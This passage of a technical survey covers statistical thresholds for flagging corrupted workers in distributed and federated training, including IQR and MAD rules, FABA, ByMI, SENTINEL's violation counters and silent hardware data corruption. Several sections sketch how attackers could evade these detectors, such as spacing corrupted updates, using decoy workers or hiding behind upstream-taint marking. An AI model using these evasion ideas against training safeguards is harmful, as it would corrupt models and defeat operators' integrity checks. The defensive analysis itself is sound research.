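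Han and colleagues call this the three-sigma rule, but they set λ to 0.5 in later experiments unless they say otherwise. They tested six values from 0.5 to 3, with four malicious clients out of ten, and 0.5 gave the best results.

The limit on standardised scores explains much of this result. With ten clients, a threshold of λ = 3 can't flag anyone. The four attackers among the ten clients can't all be more than 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so λ = 1.5, 2 and 2.5 must each miss at least one attacker in every round, and only λ = 0.5 and 1 could have caught all four.

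The low multiplier makes the rule remove honest clients even when there is no attack. If scores are normally distributed, 31 percent of honest clients lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean. The paper proves an upper bound on this probability that shrinks quickly as λ grows, but at λ = 0.5 the bound is a weak 70 percent. Applied to the eight honest norms alone, the rule sets a limit of 1.019 and removes the workers at 1.02, 1.03 and 1.05.

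A large corrupted update raises both the mean and the standard deviation of the norms, which makes the rule less likely to remove honest workers. With a corrupted norm of 3.0, the limit is 1.56, well above every honest norm. With a corrupted norm of only 1.10, the limit is 1.04, and the rule removes the honest worker at 1.05 along with the attacker. So λ = 0.5 works best against large attacks, which are the easiest to detect. In rounds without an attack, honest workers depend on the first stage not raising a false alarm to avoid being removed.

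Han and colleagues tested the method with 10, 40, 70 and 100 clients and report that it accurately filtered out the malicious ones each time. Those tests used random weights and 40 percent malicious clients, which greatly inflate μ and σ.

Xia, Tao and Li (2020) set a threshold nearly as low in *Defenses against Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, VBOR, removes every gradient more than one standard deviation from the mean gradient. For vectors, that standard deviation is the root mean square of the gradients' distances from the mean. At least one distance exceeds this value unless all are equal, so VBOR discards at least one gradient at every step where the distances differ. If honest gradients differ only by random noise of similar strength, it probably discards about half of them.

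Xia and colleagues acknowledge that VBOR can remove honest gradients, and suggest using a larger multiple of the standard deviation when few workers are corrupted. In their tests on handwritten digits, with one to three of eight workers corrupted, the best accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.1 percent, so losing honest gradients apparently did little harm on that easy task. The loss could matter more on harder tasks, or when each worker has data that no other worker has.

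### How many corrupted scores a rule can tolerate

The IQR handled one corrupted worker in nine without difficulty. Now let the workers at 1.03 and 1.05 send 3.0 as well, so that three of the nine are corrupted. The ordered norms are 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.0, and the upper limits change as follows:

| Rule | One corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 3.22 | 4.67 |
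| Tukey's upper fence | 1.09 | 6.02 |
| Median + 1.5 IQR | 1.07 | 4.03 |
| Median + 3 scaled MAD | 1.10 | 1.14 |

The upper quartile, the seventh of the nine values, is now 3.0. The IQR rises from 0.04 to 2.01, and neither IQR rule flags any worker. The median is still 1.01, because six of the nine values are honest. The distances from it are 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 for the honest workers and 1.99 for each corrupted worker, so the MAD is 0.03. The scaled MAD rule flags only the three corrupted workers.

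The breakdown point of a statistic is the smallest share of the values that someone must replace to move it arbitrarily far. Rousseeuw and Hubert give 0 percent for the standard deviation in large samples, since replacing one value is enough. They give 25 percent for the IQR and 50 percent for the MAD. The IQR breaks down once corrupted values make up the top quarter of the list, because the upper quartile is then one of them. The MAD stays bounded as long as more than half of the values are uncorrupted. It would still work in the example if a fourth worker sent 3.0.

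With five corrupted workers, the median becomes 3.0. Five of the nine distances from it are 0, so the MAD is also 0, and a two-sided rule flags all four honest workers. The MAD can also be zero without an attack, for example when more than half of the workers have the same score. Any score that differs even slightly from the median then counts as an outlier, so a detector that uses the MAD should give it a minimum value.

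The MAD trades some precision for this protection. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026), which uses the median and MAD to look for anomalies along many directions in the data, gives the MAD's efficiency on normal data as about 0.37. The MAD therefore needs roughly 2.7 times as many clean values as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally well. The IQR has the same efficiency in large normal samples, so choosing it over the MAD would not improve precision.

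These percentages refer to the scores used in the calculation, which may come from earlier steps. Three corrupted workers out of eight would break an IQR computed from a single step, but not SENTINEL's IQR of recent normal scores, as long as the detector has kept the corrupted workers' scores out of that record. A detector that recomputes its limits at each step from a handful of workers has no such record, so the MAD is the safer choice.

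### Too few scores to estimate the spread

In small samples, robust rules flag too many scores instead of too few. The quartiles of nine scores vary a lot by chance, and when they fall close together, ordinary scores lie outside the fences. In 1986, Hoaglin, Iglewicz and Tukey simulated normal samples of 5 to 300 values and found that the false alarm rate in small samples is substantially higher than the large-sample rate of 0.70 percent.

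They also studied the chance that a clean sample has at least one value outside the fences, which is more relevant for a detector that tests a group of workers at every step. According to Lin and colleagues, Hoaglin and Iglewicz found in 1987 that a multiplier of about 2.2 instead of 1.5 keeps this chance near 5 percent for samples of up to 300. Sim, Gan and Chang (2005) provide a formula that depends on the sample size and gives a multiplier of about 3.4 for nine workers, 2.9 for thirteen and 2.3 for 129.

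If the true quartiles were known, a multiplier of about 1.55 would be enough for nine workers. The rest of the increase to 3.4 is needed because the quartiles are estimated from so few scores. In the example with one corrupted worker, a multiplier of 3.4 raises Tukey's upper fence only from 1.09 to about 1.17. The corrupted norm of 3.0 is still far above the fence, but a subtler attack with a norm of 1.12 would now pass.

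Lin and colleagues propose another adjustment, based on a rule that William Chauvenet published in 1863. Chauvenet rejected a measurement if a value at least that extreme had a probability below 0.5/n, where n is the number of measurements. The limit therefore moves outwards as the sample grows. His rule uses the mean and standard deviation, which outliers can distort enough to escape rejection. Lin and colleagues instead use the same probability to set fences based on quartiles.

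A false-alarm rate of 0.5/n for each of n values suits a scientist with a single dataset better than it suits a training run. It produces half a false alarm per sample on average, whatever the sample's size. Someone checking one table of measurements can investigate a false alarm, but a detector that tests all its workers at each of 10,000 steps would raise about 5,000 of them. Letting the multiplier depend on n is still useful, but the target rate has to be much lower.

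### Scores with a long upper tail

All the rates so far are based on a symmetric bell curve, which distances often don't follow. Distances can't be negative but can be very large. *Bounded AUKS* (2026), a paper on evaluating anomaly detectors, describes anomaly scores as typically right-skewed with a heavy tail.

Han and colleagues argue that scores in federated learning are roughly normal, partly because a distance adds up many parameters and partly because of the central limit theorem, "especially when the number of clients is at least 30". The first reason is somewhat convincing if the differences in individual parameters are mostly independent noise. But if one client's data make its whole update longer, adding up more parameters doesn't average that out. The second reason is weaker because the theorem applies to sums and averages, and having more clients doesn't change the shape of the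 distribution each client's score comes from.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed, is a simple model of skewed scores. Suppose honest scores have a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Their quartiles are 0.71 and 1.40, so the IQR is 0.69 and Tukey's upper fence is 1.40 + 1.5 × 0.69, or 2.43. About 3.8 percent of honest scores are above this fence, more than ten times the 0.35 percent expected for normally distributed scores. The lower fence is negative, so it can't flag anything.

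The calculated upper limits for this distribution are:

| Rule | Upper limit | Honest scores above it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 2.94 | 1.5% |
| Tukey's upper fence | 2.43 | 3.8% |
| Median + 1.5 IQR | 2.03 | 7.8% |
| Median + 3 scaled MAD | 2.45 | 3.6% |
| Median + 2.5 unscaled MAD | 1.82 | 12% |
| Tukey's upper fence on the logarithms | 3.85 | 0.35% |
| Adjusted boxplot | 3.36 | 0.8% |

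The MAD does no better than the IQR here. Its high breakdown point protects against corrupted values, but the rule still assumes that honest scores extend equally far on both sides of the median.

Taking logarithms first brings the false alarm rate back to the rate for normal data, because the logarithms in this example are exactly normal. The rule then judges scores by ratios instead of differences. It works only for positive scores, and real scores won't be perfectly lognormal, so an operator should check the shape of the honest scores before relying on it. It also lets more corruption through, so a corrupted score of 3 would be above Tukey's ordinary fence but below the log-scale fence.

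The other remedy in the table keeps the original scores and moves the fences. Hubert and Vandervieren (2008), in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions*, add a measure of skewness called the medcouple, M. To compute it, take every pair of one value below the median and one above it. For each pair, subtract the lower value's distance from the median from the upper value's distance, and divide by the gap between the two values. M is the median of the results. It runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when the upper tail is longer. For M ≥ 0 the fences are

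Q1 − 1.5 · e^(−4M) · IQR  and  Q3 + 1.5 · e^(3M) · IQR

These formulas appear in *Statistics for Skewness-adjusted Boxplots*, part of the documentation for the R statistics package robustbase. The Python package RobPy implements the same fences. When M is negative, the factors become e^(−3M) for the lower fence and e^(4M) for the upper. When M is 0, both fences are Tukey's.

Hubert and Vandervieren chose the numbers 3 and 4 through simulation rather than theory. According to *Semiparametric regression in Stata*, they tried a wide range of moderately skewed distributions and looked for a rule that left 0.7 percent of the values outside the fences. For the lognormal example, M is about 0.21, which moves the upper fence from 2.43 to 3.36.

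With few workers, corrupted scores can look like skewness. In the nine-worker example with one corrupted norm of 3.0, M is 0 and the fences don't move. With two corrupted norms, M rises to 0.33. The upper fence moves from 1.09 to 1.19 and still catches both, but the lower fence rises to 0.974 and flags the honest worker at 0.96. With three, the upper quartile is corrupted and the rule fails, as do the other IQR rules. The adjusted boxplot is therefore better suited to a long record of mostly clean scores than to a single step with nine workers.

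### Removing a fixed number

A detector can avoid estimating the spread by always discarding the same number of updates. Xia and colleagues do this in FABA, their alternative to VBOR. The server averages all gradients, discards the one furthest from the average, recomputes the average, and repeats until it has discarded a share α of the gradients, where α is the assumed share of corrupted workers. Because the number of discards is fixed, an outlier can't avoid removal by inflating the standard deviation.

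It is difficult to choose how many updates the server should discard. If it discards q updates and b are corrupted, it loses at least q − b honest updates when q is larger than b, and keeps at least b − q corrupted ones when q is smaller. With eight workers and α = 0.25, the server discards two gradients at every step, which wastes a quarter of the computation throughout training if no workers are corrupted.

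This rule has a reasonable defence. Suppose every honest gradient lies within ε of the honest average. Xia and colleagues prove that every gradient left after the removals then lies within ε/(1 − 2α) of that average, which is 2ε when α is 0.25. A corrupted gradient can therefore survive in place of an honest one only if it is fairly close to the honest gradients, so it can't do much damage in one step. The argument holds only if α is at least the true share of corrupted workers, and it doesn't protect individual workers whose gradients the server discards.

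Xia and colleagues suggest starting with a small α and raising it if there seem to be more corrupted workers. They also mention fixing it at 0.5 to be safe, but their bound grows without limit as α approaches 0.5, and that setting would discard half of the gradients at every step.

The same trade-off affects comparisons between detectors. Han and colleagues compare their method with m-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps m models instead of one, and set m to 5 out of 10. In the tests with one malicious client, m-Krum therefore discarded at least four of the nine honest models in every round. They suggest that keeping a fixed number of models may explain why m-Krum failed on their text-prediction task. That criticism is fair for m = 5, but m-Krum might have done much better if it had kept eight or nine models.

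When workers exchange models directly with their neighbours, no single number of models to discard suits every worker. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) proposes a rule for this case called the iterative outlier scissor. Each worker repeatedly discards the neighbour's model furthest from a weighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models, until it has discarded as many as it believes are corrupted. One of the paper's test networks has ten honest and two corrupted workers, and each pair is connected with a probability of 0.7. On average, about half of the honest workers in such a network have fewer than two corrupted neighbours. If every worker discarded two models to be safe, those workers would always discard at least one honest model.

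Removing a fixed percentage of the current scores, such as the top 5 percent, flags someone at every step, even when nobody attacks. A limit based on past honest scores avoids this, because all the current scores can fall below it. If the limit is the 99th percentile of a long clean record, about 1 percent of later honest scores will exceed it, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the distribution stays the same. The chance that a new honest score exceeds all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1), so even with the highest past score as the limit, a false alarm rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 clean scores, and a rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999.

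## Turning many flags into a decision

An outlier rule tests one score at a time, but a worker sends thousands of updates, and the operator eventually has to decide whether to keep that worker. Acting on every flag would be a mistake even with a fairly accurate test.

### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose 128 workers send updates and one is corrupted. The detector uses Tukey's fences, which flag 0.70 percent of honest scores if those scores are normally distributed. The corrupted worker's scores have the same spread but average 3σ higher, so about 62 percent of them lie above the upper fence at 2.70σ. In an average step, the detector raises 0.62 correct flags and 127 × 0.007, or 0.89, false ones, so only about 41 percent of its flags are correct. This figure and the ban rates below are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured.

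If the operator excluded each worker at its first flag, half of the honest workers would be gone after about 100 steps. SENTINEL runs eight tests per step. If each had an independent false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector would flag 7.7 percent of honest workers, or about ten, at every step, and the same rule would exclude half of the honest workers within nine steps.

One remedy is a much stricter limit. To keep the chance of even one false flag below 5 percent over 10,000 steps, each of the 1.27 million tests of honest workers needs a false alarm rate of about 4 in 100 million. If scores are normal, that requires a limit of about 5.5σ. The corrupted worker would then exceed the limit in only 0.6 percent of steps, so its first flag would take about 160 steps on average. Keeping a looser limit and requiring several flags is usually better.

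### Counting violations

SENTINEL counts violations for each worker. Each flagged step adds one, and the verifier bans a worker that reaches five. It bans a worker immediately if a score is about 100 times over its limit. After 100 consecutive clean steps, the count drops by one, which Dolatabadi and colleagues call forgiveness.

Five flags are far stronger evidence of corruption than one. In the example with 128 workers, the corrupted worker needs about eight steps to collect five flags and has a 99.98 percent chance of collecting them within 20 steps. If flags are independent, the chance that any of the 127 honest workers collects five flags in the same 20 steps is about 3 in 100,000.

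In the experiments on the C4 dataset, SENTINEL took six or seven steps on average to ban workers in most of the activation attacks. It took a single step to ban workers that sent random values as gradients, because their scores were extreme enough for an immediate ban. Workers that sent gradients with subtle noise took 102 to 230 steps to ban, and more than a fifth of them were never caught.

How safe honest workers are depends very strongly on their false alarm rate:

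| Honest worker flagged in | Chance of five or more flags in 100 steps | Average time to a ban, with forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of steps | less than 1 in 10 million | 10 million steps |
| 0.44% of steps | 0.009% | 10,000 steps |
| 0.7% of steps | 0.07% | 2,100 steps |
| 7.7% of steps | 89% | 65 steps |

The last column assumes that the count of clean steps restarts after each reduction. At a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent, a ban within any given 100 steps is very unlikely, but an honest worker would still be banned after 2,100 steps on average. The detector flags it about once every 143 steps, and roughly half of the gaps between flags are too short to lower the counter. Increases and reductions nearly balance, so the counter moves up and down until it reaches five by chance. Even if 100 clean steps reset the counter to zero, the average would only rise to about 4,300 steps. Such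 a rule therefore needs a false alarm rate that suits the length of the run.

Forgiving violations also lets an attacker avoid removal by spacing out its corrupted updates. A worker that sends one corrupted update every 101 steps never has more than one violation, provided the corruption isn't extreme. The system therefore has to neutralise each flagged update separately.

### Flags that come together

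The calculations assume that tests are independent, but real flags tend to cluster because some honest workers have unusual data or slightly different hardware, and the detector flags them repeatedly. Suppose 5 percent of honest workers trigger a flag in 14 percent of their steps and the rest never do. The overall false alarm rate is still 0.7 percent, but nearly all of that 5 percent would collect five flags within 100 steps. The share of honest workers facing a ban would be almost 70 times as high as it would be if flags were independent.

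A moving average can cause clusters too. If the average is off at one step, it will still be off at the next, and an honest worker's scores will be too high at both. Different distances computed from the same vector also tend to rise together, but this helps honest workers by keeping the combined false alarm rate of the eight tests below 7.7 percent.

A change in the data can affect a whole stage at once. SENTINEL clears the flags when they cover more than half of a stage's remaining workers, but the published pseudocode doesn't undo the violations already counted in that step. With a decay rate of 0.9, the average moves only about 41 percent of the way to a new level in five steps. An implementation that follows the pseudocode exactly could therefore ban honest workers after a large enough shift, before the average catches up.

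Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran SENTINEL without any attackers and report 100 percent precision. A single false ban would have reduced precision to zero, so SENTINEL must have banned no honest workers. With a false alarm rate of 7.7 percent, it would have banned nearly all of them within a few hundred steps. The final loss was 3.819, against 3.821 without SENTINEL.

The settings explain much of the difference. In this experiment the target false alarm rate was 0.01 percent for each activation test and 0.1 percent for each gradient test. With four tests of each kind, the combined rate is at most 0.44 percent. The limits also had to differ from the median score by at least 15 percent of its value for activations and 5 percent for gradients, so trivial deviations couldn't raise a flag.

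Even at a combined false-alarm rate of 0.44 percent, more than a quarter of honest workers would probably have reached five violations in the 4,000 steps that SENTINEL checked, which followed a 1,000-step warm-up without checks. If the four tests of each kind always raised their false alarms together, the combined rate would be 0.11 percent, and each honest worker would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being banned. The true rate was presumably closer to 0.11 percent.

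A clean run of 5,000 steps is a weak test of errors that build up slowly. Dolatabadi and colleagues also trained for 30,000 steps. Half of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and they attacked one at a time. For the larger of two models on C4, precision was 76 percent and recall was 86.4 percent. These percentages are consistent with SENTINEL banning 38 of 44 attackers and 12 honest workers. The false bans might come from accumulated flags, the attacks' effects on other workers, or both.

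### Repeating the test from the start

A detector can also repeat a short piece of training and check which clients stand out each time. *Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning* (Pang, Ergetu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to look for unusual clients before the main training. The server trains for two rounds with plain averaging and measures the average distance from each client's weights to the other clients' weights. It records which clients are in the top tenth by this distance, then starts again. A client counts as an outlier only if it is in the top tenth in at least four repetitions.

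They measure after the second round because random starting weights add noise to the first, while later averaging makes the clients more alike. They put the result into a prompt for a language model rather than using it to ban clients, and the model recommends a method for combining the updates, such as Krum.

The paper reports results for five repetitions. A client with a 10 percent chance of being in the top tenth each time then has only a 0.05 percent chance of being there at least four times. The protection is weaker with few clients. With only four, the most distant one is always in the top tenth, so each client has a 25 percent chance of being there in each repetition. The chance that one of the four reaches the limit of four by luck is then about 6 percent.

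Pang and colleagues tested the procedure on machine-bearing data with simulated problems. A client with flipped labels was an outlier in all five repetitions, and a client with corrupted features and labels was an outlier in four. A client with random label errors was an outlier in three, so the procedure didn't flag it. When clients differed only in their features or proportions of labels, none was an outlier in more than two repetitions.

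These results are encouraging, but they come from a handful of cases, and one of the two detections only just met the limit. Repetition removes chance effects from the starting point or batch order, but a client's data stay the same each time, so one honest client whose data differed from everyone else's could easily be in the top tenth all five times. The experiment with different features did not test this case, because every client's data varied to some degree and no single client stood out.

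### Estimating how many flags are false

Violation counters don't show what share of the flagged workers are honest. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that share, with the share counted as zero when nobody is flagged. *ByMI* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets a threshold that aims to keep the FDR below a chosen level α, such as 10 percent.

Each worker randomly splits its data into two equal halves and computes a gradient on each, g₁ and g₂. The server combines all the first-half gradients into a centre c, using a method that a minority of corrupted values can't move far. It then gives each worker the score

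W = (g₁ − c)ᵀ Ω (g₂ − c)

To compute the score, the basic version multiplies each entry's two deviations, uses Ω to divide the product by that entry's variance, and sums the results over all entries.

An honest worker's two deviations are independent noise, so their product is about as likely to be negative as positive. With a single entry and a variance of 1, for example, deviations of 0.3 and −0.2 give a score of −0.06. If something is wrong with all of a worker's data, both halves shift in the same direction, and deviations of, say, 2.1 and 1.9 give a score of 3.99.

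The negative scores therefore show how large the honest positive scores are likely to be. If two workers score −3 or lower, then probably about two honest workers score 3 or higher. ByMI uses this to choose the threshold L, the smallest positive ℓ for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −ℓ) / (number of scores ≥ ℓ) ≤ α

The method flags every worker with a score of at least L, or nobody if no threshold meets the condition. Suppose 28 scores are at least 1.5 and three are −1.5 or lower. The estimate is (3 + 1)/28, or 14 percent, which is too high for a 10 percent target. If 25 scores are at least 2 and only one is −2 or lower, the estimate is (1 + 1)/25, or 8 percent, so a threshold of 2 is acceptable.

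Adding 1 to the numerator makes the estimate cautious, but it also sets a minimum number of flags. Even with no large negative scores, the fraction is 1 divided by the number of flagged workers, so ByMI must flag at least ten workers or none at a 10 percent target, and at least 20 or none at 5 percent. At either target, this rule could never flag a worker in a SENTINEL stage with eight workers.

The method can't do much about a few corrupted workers, even in a large pool. If only five workers are corrupted, at least half the workers in any flagged group of ten or more are honest. To keep the average share of honest workers among those flagged at 10 percent, the method can flag anyone in at most a fifth of cases.

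The minimum makes false alarms rare when nobody is corrupted. If honest scores are perfectly symmetric and independent, ByMI flags someone almost only when the ten scores largest in absolute value are all positive, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. In a run of 10,000 steps, this would happen about ten times, and each time ByMI would flag at least ten honest workers. An operator who checks every step would therefore still need to count flags across steps before excluding anyone.

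### When ByMI's guarantee holds

Qian and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most α if the scores of honest workers are exactly symmetric around zero. Otherwise, the bound rises with the asymmetry. To show that the asymmetry is small, they assume that honest workers' data come from one distribution, the gradients don't have extremely heavy tails, and the centre is close to the true honest average. An error in the centre adds the same offset to both of a worker's deviations, which makes honest scores lean to one side.

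The condition on the centre is hard to meet. One term in the error of the paper's best estimators is proportional to √(ϱ/n), where ϱ is the share of corrupted workers and n is the number of examples per worker. The FDR bound multiplies this error by slightly more than √n, so more data per worker doesn't bring the bound down to α unless ϱ also shrinks. The guarantee is therefore most useful when few workers are corrupted, although ByMI can't act on fewer than ten flags.

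In practice the method did better than this suggests. Qian and colleagues divided image datasets among 149 workers, or 124 for CIFAR-10, and gave a tenth of them altered data. The model was a simple classifier with 200 parameters. The table gives the FDR and recall at the first training step, with a target of 10 percent:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByMI, filtered centre | 6.8% / 98.1% | 7.1% / 92.8% | 5.5% / 81.7% |
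| ByMI, geometric median | 10.2% / 97.4% | 9.1% / 92.1% | 7.4% / 76.4% |
| Krum distances | 27.1% / 93.8% | 36.4% / 81.7% | 52.5% / 59.4% |
| FABA | 25.2% / 96.2% | 32.2% / 87.1% | 50.6% / 61.8% |
| Conventional test | 88.3% / 99.9% | 68.9% / 98.6% | 54.1% / 84.6% |

The conventional test calculates how improbable each worker's distance would be under a theoretical distribution, which evidently fits these gradients badly. The comparison with Krum and FABA is less fair, because the experimenters had them flag 1.2 times the true number of corrupted workers, so at least a sixth of their flags had to be false. The actual share of false flags was well above that for both methods, so ByMI does have an advantage, though a smaller one than it appears.

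The choice of centre mattered more as corruption increased. With a fifth of the MNIST workers corrupted, the FDR was 8.9 percent with the filtered centre but 27.9 percent with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

In a test with a small neural network, a tenth of the workers sent the honest average multiplied by a negative number. ByMI with the filtered centre had a recall of 70 percent and caught every corrupted worker in 70 percent of runs, so it must have caught none in the other 30 percent. This all-or-nothing result fits the minimum of ten flags, especially since the corrupted workers all sent the same update.

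A worker that falsifies both gradients could defeat the method. It could send a g₁ close to the expected centre and put all the corruption in g₂, so its score would be near zero but the average of its two gradients would still be harmful. A worker could also act as a decoy by sending two opposite deviations to get a large negative score. At a 10 percent target, one decoy raises the minimum number of flags from 10 to 20, and three raise it to 40. In a pool with 15 corrupted workers, a single decoy could be enough to keep the rest from being flagged.

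Qian and colleagues mainly model workers with bad data, and they leave more aggressive behaviour, such as tampering with messages in transit, to future work. They also ask whether the method could avoid splitting the data, since each half gives a noisier gradient than the whole. The two later methods discussed here, SENTINEL and the procedure of Pang and colleagues, count repeated flags instead of estimating an FDR.

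### What to do with a flagged update

The right response depends partly on what it costs when the flag is false:

| Response | Cost of a false flag |
|---|---|
| Skip the update | One batch of honest work |
| Substitute a running average | One batch of honest work, and a less accurate step |
| Recompute the update | The computation for one update |
| Exclude the worker | All of its future work and data |

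Data-parallel training loses little by skipping one honest update out of 128, because the average of the other 127 is almost as good. In a pipeline, however, one flag can spoil a batch that many workers have processed. SENTINEL's standard model has 13 stages that untrusted workers can run. If each worker has a 0.7 percent false alarm rate, 8.7 percent of batches get at least one false flag. If the rate is 7.7 percent, 65 percent of batches do.

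When a SENTINEL verifier flags a worker's activations, the batch continues through the later stages, but during the backward pass the affected workers receive a stored running average of gradients instead of the actual gradients. They can keep working at the same pace, and an attacker gets no sign of detection. Dolatabadi and colleagues saw no effect on the training curves, which they attribute to the many other workers still sending useful gradients.

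The stored average isn't the correct gradient for the current text, so the substitution mainly keeps the pipeline running. Sending zeros would be simpler, but Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that it would effectively stall training in the affected pipeline. They also say the choice doesn't affect convergence in their SWARM version, where each batch takes a different route. The stored average may itself be close to zero.

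Of these responses, only recomputing the update can establish whether the flag was right. In the example with 128 workers and Tukey's fences, the detector raises about 1.5 flags per step, so checking them all would add roughly 1.2 percent to the computation. Checking would add about 8 percent at a 7.7 percent false alarm rate, and duplicating all the work, as Lu and colleagues proposed, would add 100 percent. Checking only flagged updates misses any corruption that raised no flag, and it requires access to the worker's data. Recomputing is most attractive for suspected hardware faults in a single data centre.

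Excluding workers is the hardest response to justify on statistical evidence alone, although the harm may not show up in the loss. In one run on the FineWeb dataset, attackers flipped the signs of 10 percent of their activations. SENTINEL had 51.1 percent precision and 100 percent recall, which is consistent with banning 24 attackers and 23 honest workers. The final loss was 3.829, compared with 3.818 in the attack-free run. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that a system like SWARM has many workers at each stage, so losing some doesn't necessarily slow it down.

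False bans can weaken the detector. Suppose three of eight workers at a stage are malicious, and the verifier wrongly bans three of the honest ones. The attackers are now three of the remaining five, more than half of the stage, so if all three attack together, SENTINEL will clear their flags. An operator with enough compute would do better to recompute a few of a worker's updates before banning it.

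### When one corrupted stage makes the others look corrupted

In a pipeline, honest workers that receive corrupted activations also produce abnormal output, so one corrupted worker can cause false flags at many stages in the same step. If the corrupted worker is at stage 3 of 16, a verifier that tested each stage separately could flag 14 workers, 13 of them honest. If the same 14 workers were flagged in five such steps, the verifier would ban them all.

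Corrupted gradients cause the same problem in the opposite direction. If the worker at stage 10 sends a corrupted gradient, the gradients from stages 9 down to 1 will also be wrong.

SENTINEL attributes the fault to the first worker it flags along the path. The verifier at that stage notifies the verifiers at later stages, which mark the batch as "tainted by upstream". They don't count violations against the workers that process the batch, and they keep its values out of their averages and their records of normal scores. When the flag is for a gradient, the verifiers mark the workers at earlier stages in the same way and send them the stored average gradient.

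The marking protects honest workers but can hide a second attacker. If the workers at stages 3 and 8 both corrupt the same batch, the verifier at stage 8 doesn't test its worker on that batch. In a fixed pipeline, the second attacker would become visible only after the first had stopped or lost its place, which usually takes a few steps. An attacker whose flags are rare enough to be forgiven could hide a second attacker repeatedly, but only on the batches it corrupts itself.

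Blaming the first flagged worker also assumes that corruption is most visible where it begins. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that small errors can grow as they pass through the model and cross a threshold only several stages later. An attacker at stage 3 might stay just below its threshold while the honest worker at stage 6 exceeds its own. SENTINEL would count the violation against the worker at stage 6, and the marking would protect only the workers after that stage.

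## Setting thresholds for hardware faults in large training runs

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when a faulty processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The usual hardware protection doesn't catch it. Memory usually has error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal when a stored value has changed, but these codes don't check arithmetic. If a multiplication comes out wrong, the next operation uses the wrong number.

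A faulty chip is in some ways easier to catch than an attacker because it doesn't try to evade detection. It is usually the only faulty worker at that step, so the other workers' updates remain a good reference, and in a data centre a false alarm may require repeating only one step. But faults are rare and intermittent, so there is very little real corruption to test a threshold on.

### How often hardware corrupts training

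Two studies from July 2026 describe silent data corruption (SDC) in ByteDance's production clusters. The first, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), presents AEGIS, a system that checks training jobs while they run. Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS identified 18 SDC incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86 percent. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure.

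That is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, so a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days. Other companies' figures are similar. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini, and Meta's count of six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. The true rates may be higher, since AEGIS runs some checks on only a sample of operations.

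In the second study, *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance examined 23 defective GPUs. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40 percent appeared about a year after deployment. Some GPUs failed only in particular operations, number formats or ranges of input values. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts all looked normal.

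The faults are also hard to reproduce. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in at least six of the runs but at different steps, whereas a software bug would normally cause a failure at the same step each time. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the computations that had raised an alarm, some defective GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

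The diagnosis system SDCHunter starts after a symptom such as a crash or a loss spike. It splits the workers into two halves, gives both the same batches, and compares hashes of the values that pass between pipeline stages. If the hashes differ and it isn't clear which half is wrong, SDCHunter runs a third replica on spare machines to find out. The job can then continue without the suspect group, usually within an hour, while a slower layer-by-layer comparison finds the faulty GPU.

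This comparison needs no statistical threshold. ByteDance fixes the order of every addition and message during training, so healthy machines produce identical results and any difference is evidence of a fault. Fixing the order changed the step time by less than 0.01 percent. The overhead was far higher in Verde, presumably because Verde also has to produce identical results on different types of hardware.

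Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with methods that watch for unusual values:

| Method | Defective GPUs detected | Injected faults detected | Average delay for injected faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 25%, together with gradient norm | 16% | 127 steps |
| Gradient norm | 25%, together with loss | 17% | 109 steps |
| Calculated bounds on optimiser values | 50% | 33% | 25 steps |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps |

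The 100 percent is a share of GPUs already confirmed as defective, which may leave out defective GPUs that never cause a visible symptom, so the 91 percent for injected faults is probably a better guide. The low figures for loss and gradient norm matter more here, because most operators already monitor them.

AEGIS checks for hardware faults without waiting for symptoms. Many training systems discard activations to save memory and compute them again during the backward pass. AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of each result and checks that the two match exactly, which requires no threshold. This method detected 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums and warnings based on them, which do need a threshold, detected the other six.

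### Why the gradient norm misses most faults

Ma and colleagues measured the size of the errors that real faults cause. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy machine doing the same training. After every step they copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one so errors couldn't build up. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1 percent of the true gradient's norm on the worst machine, or 3.7 percent on the other 14.

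An error of 5.1 percent can change the norm by at most 5.1 percent, and only if it points in the same direction as the gradient or directly against it. An unrelated error in a long vector is nearly at right angles to the gradient. The norm then grows by a factor of

√(1 + 0.051²) ≈ 1.0013

which is an increase of 0.13 percent. If normal norms vary by 2 percent from batch to batch, a three-sigma limit lies 6 percent above the mean. Even the worst error in the study, pointing in the worst direction, would stay below that limit if the norm was otherwise average. Lowering the limit enough to catch a change of 0.13 percent would flag nearly half of all clean steps.

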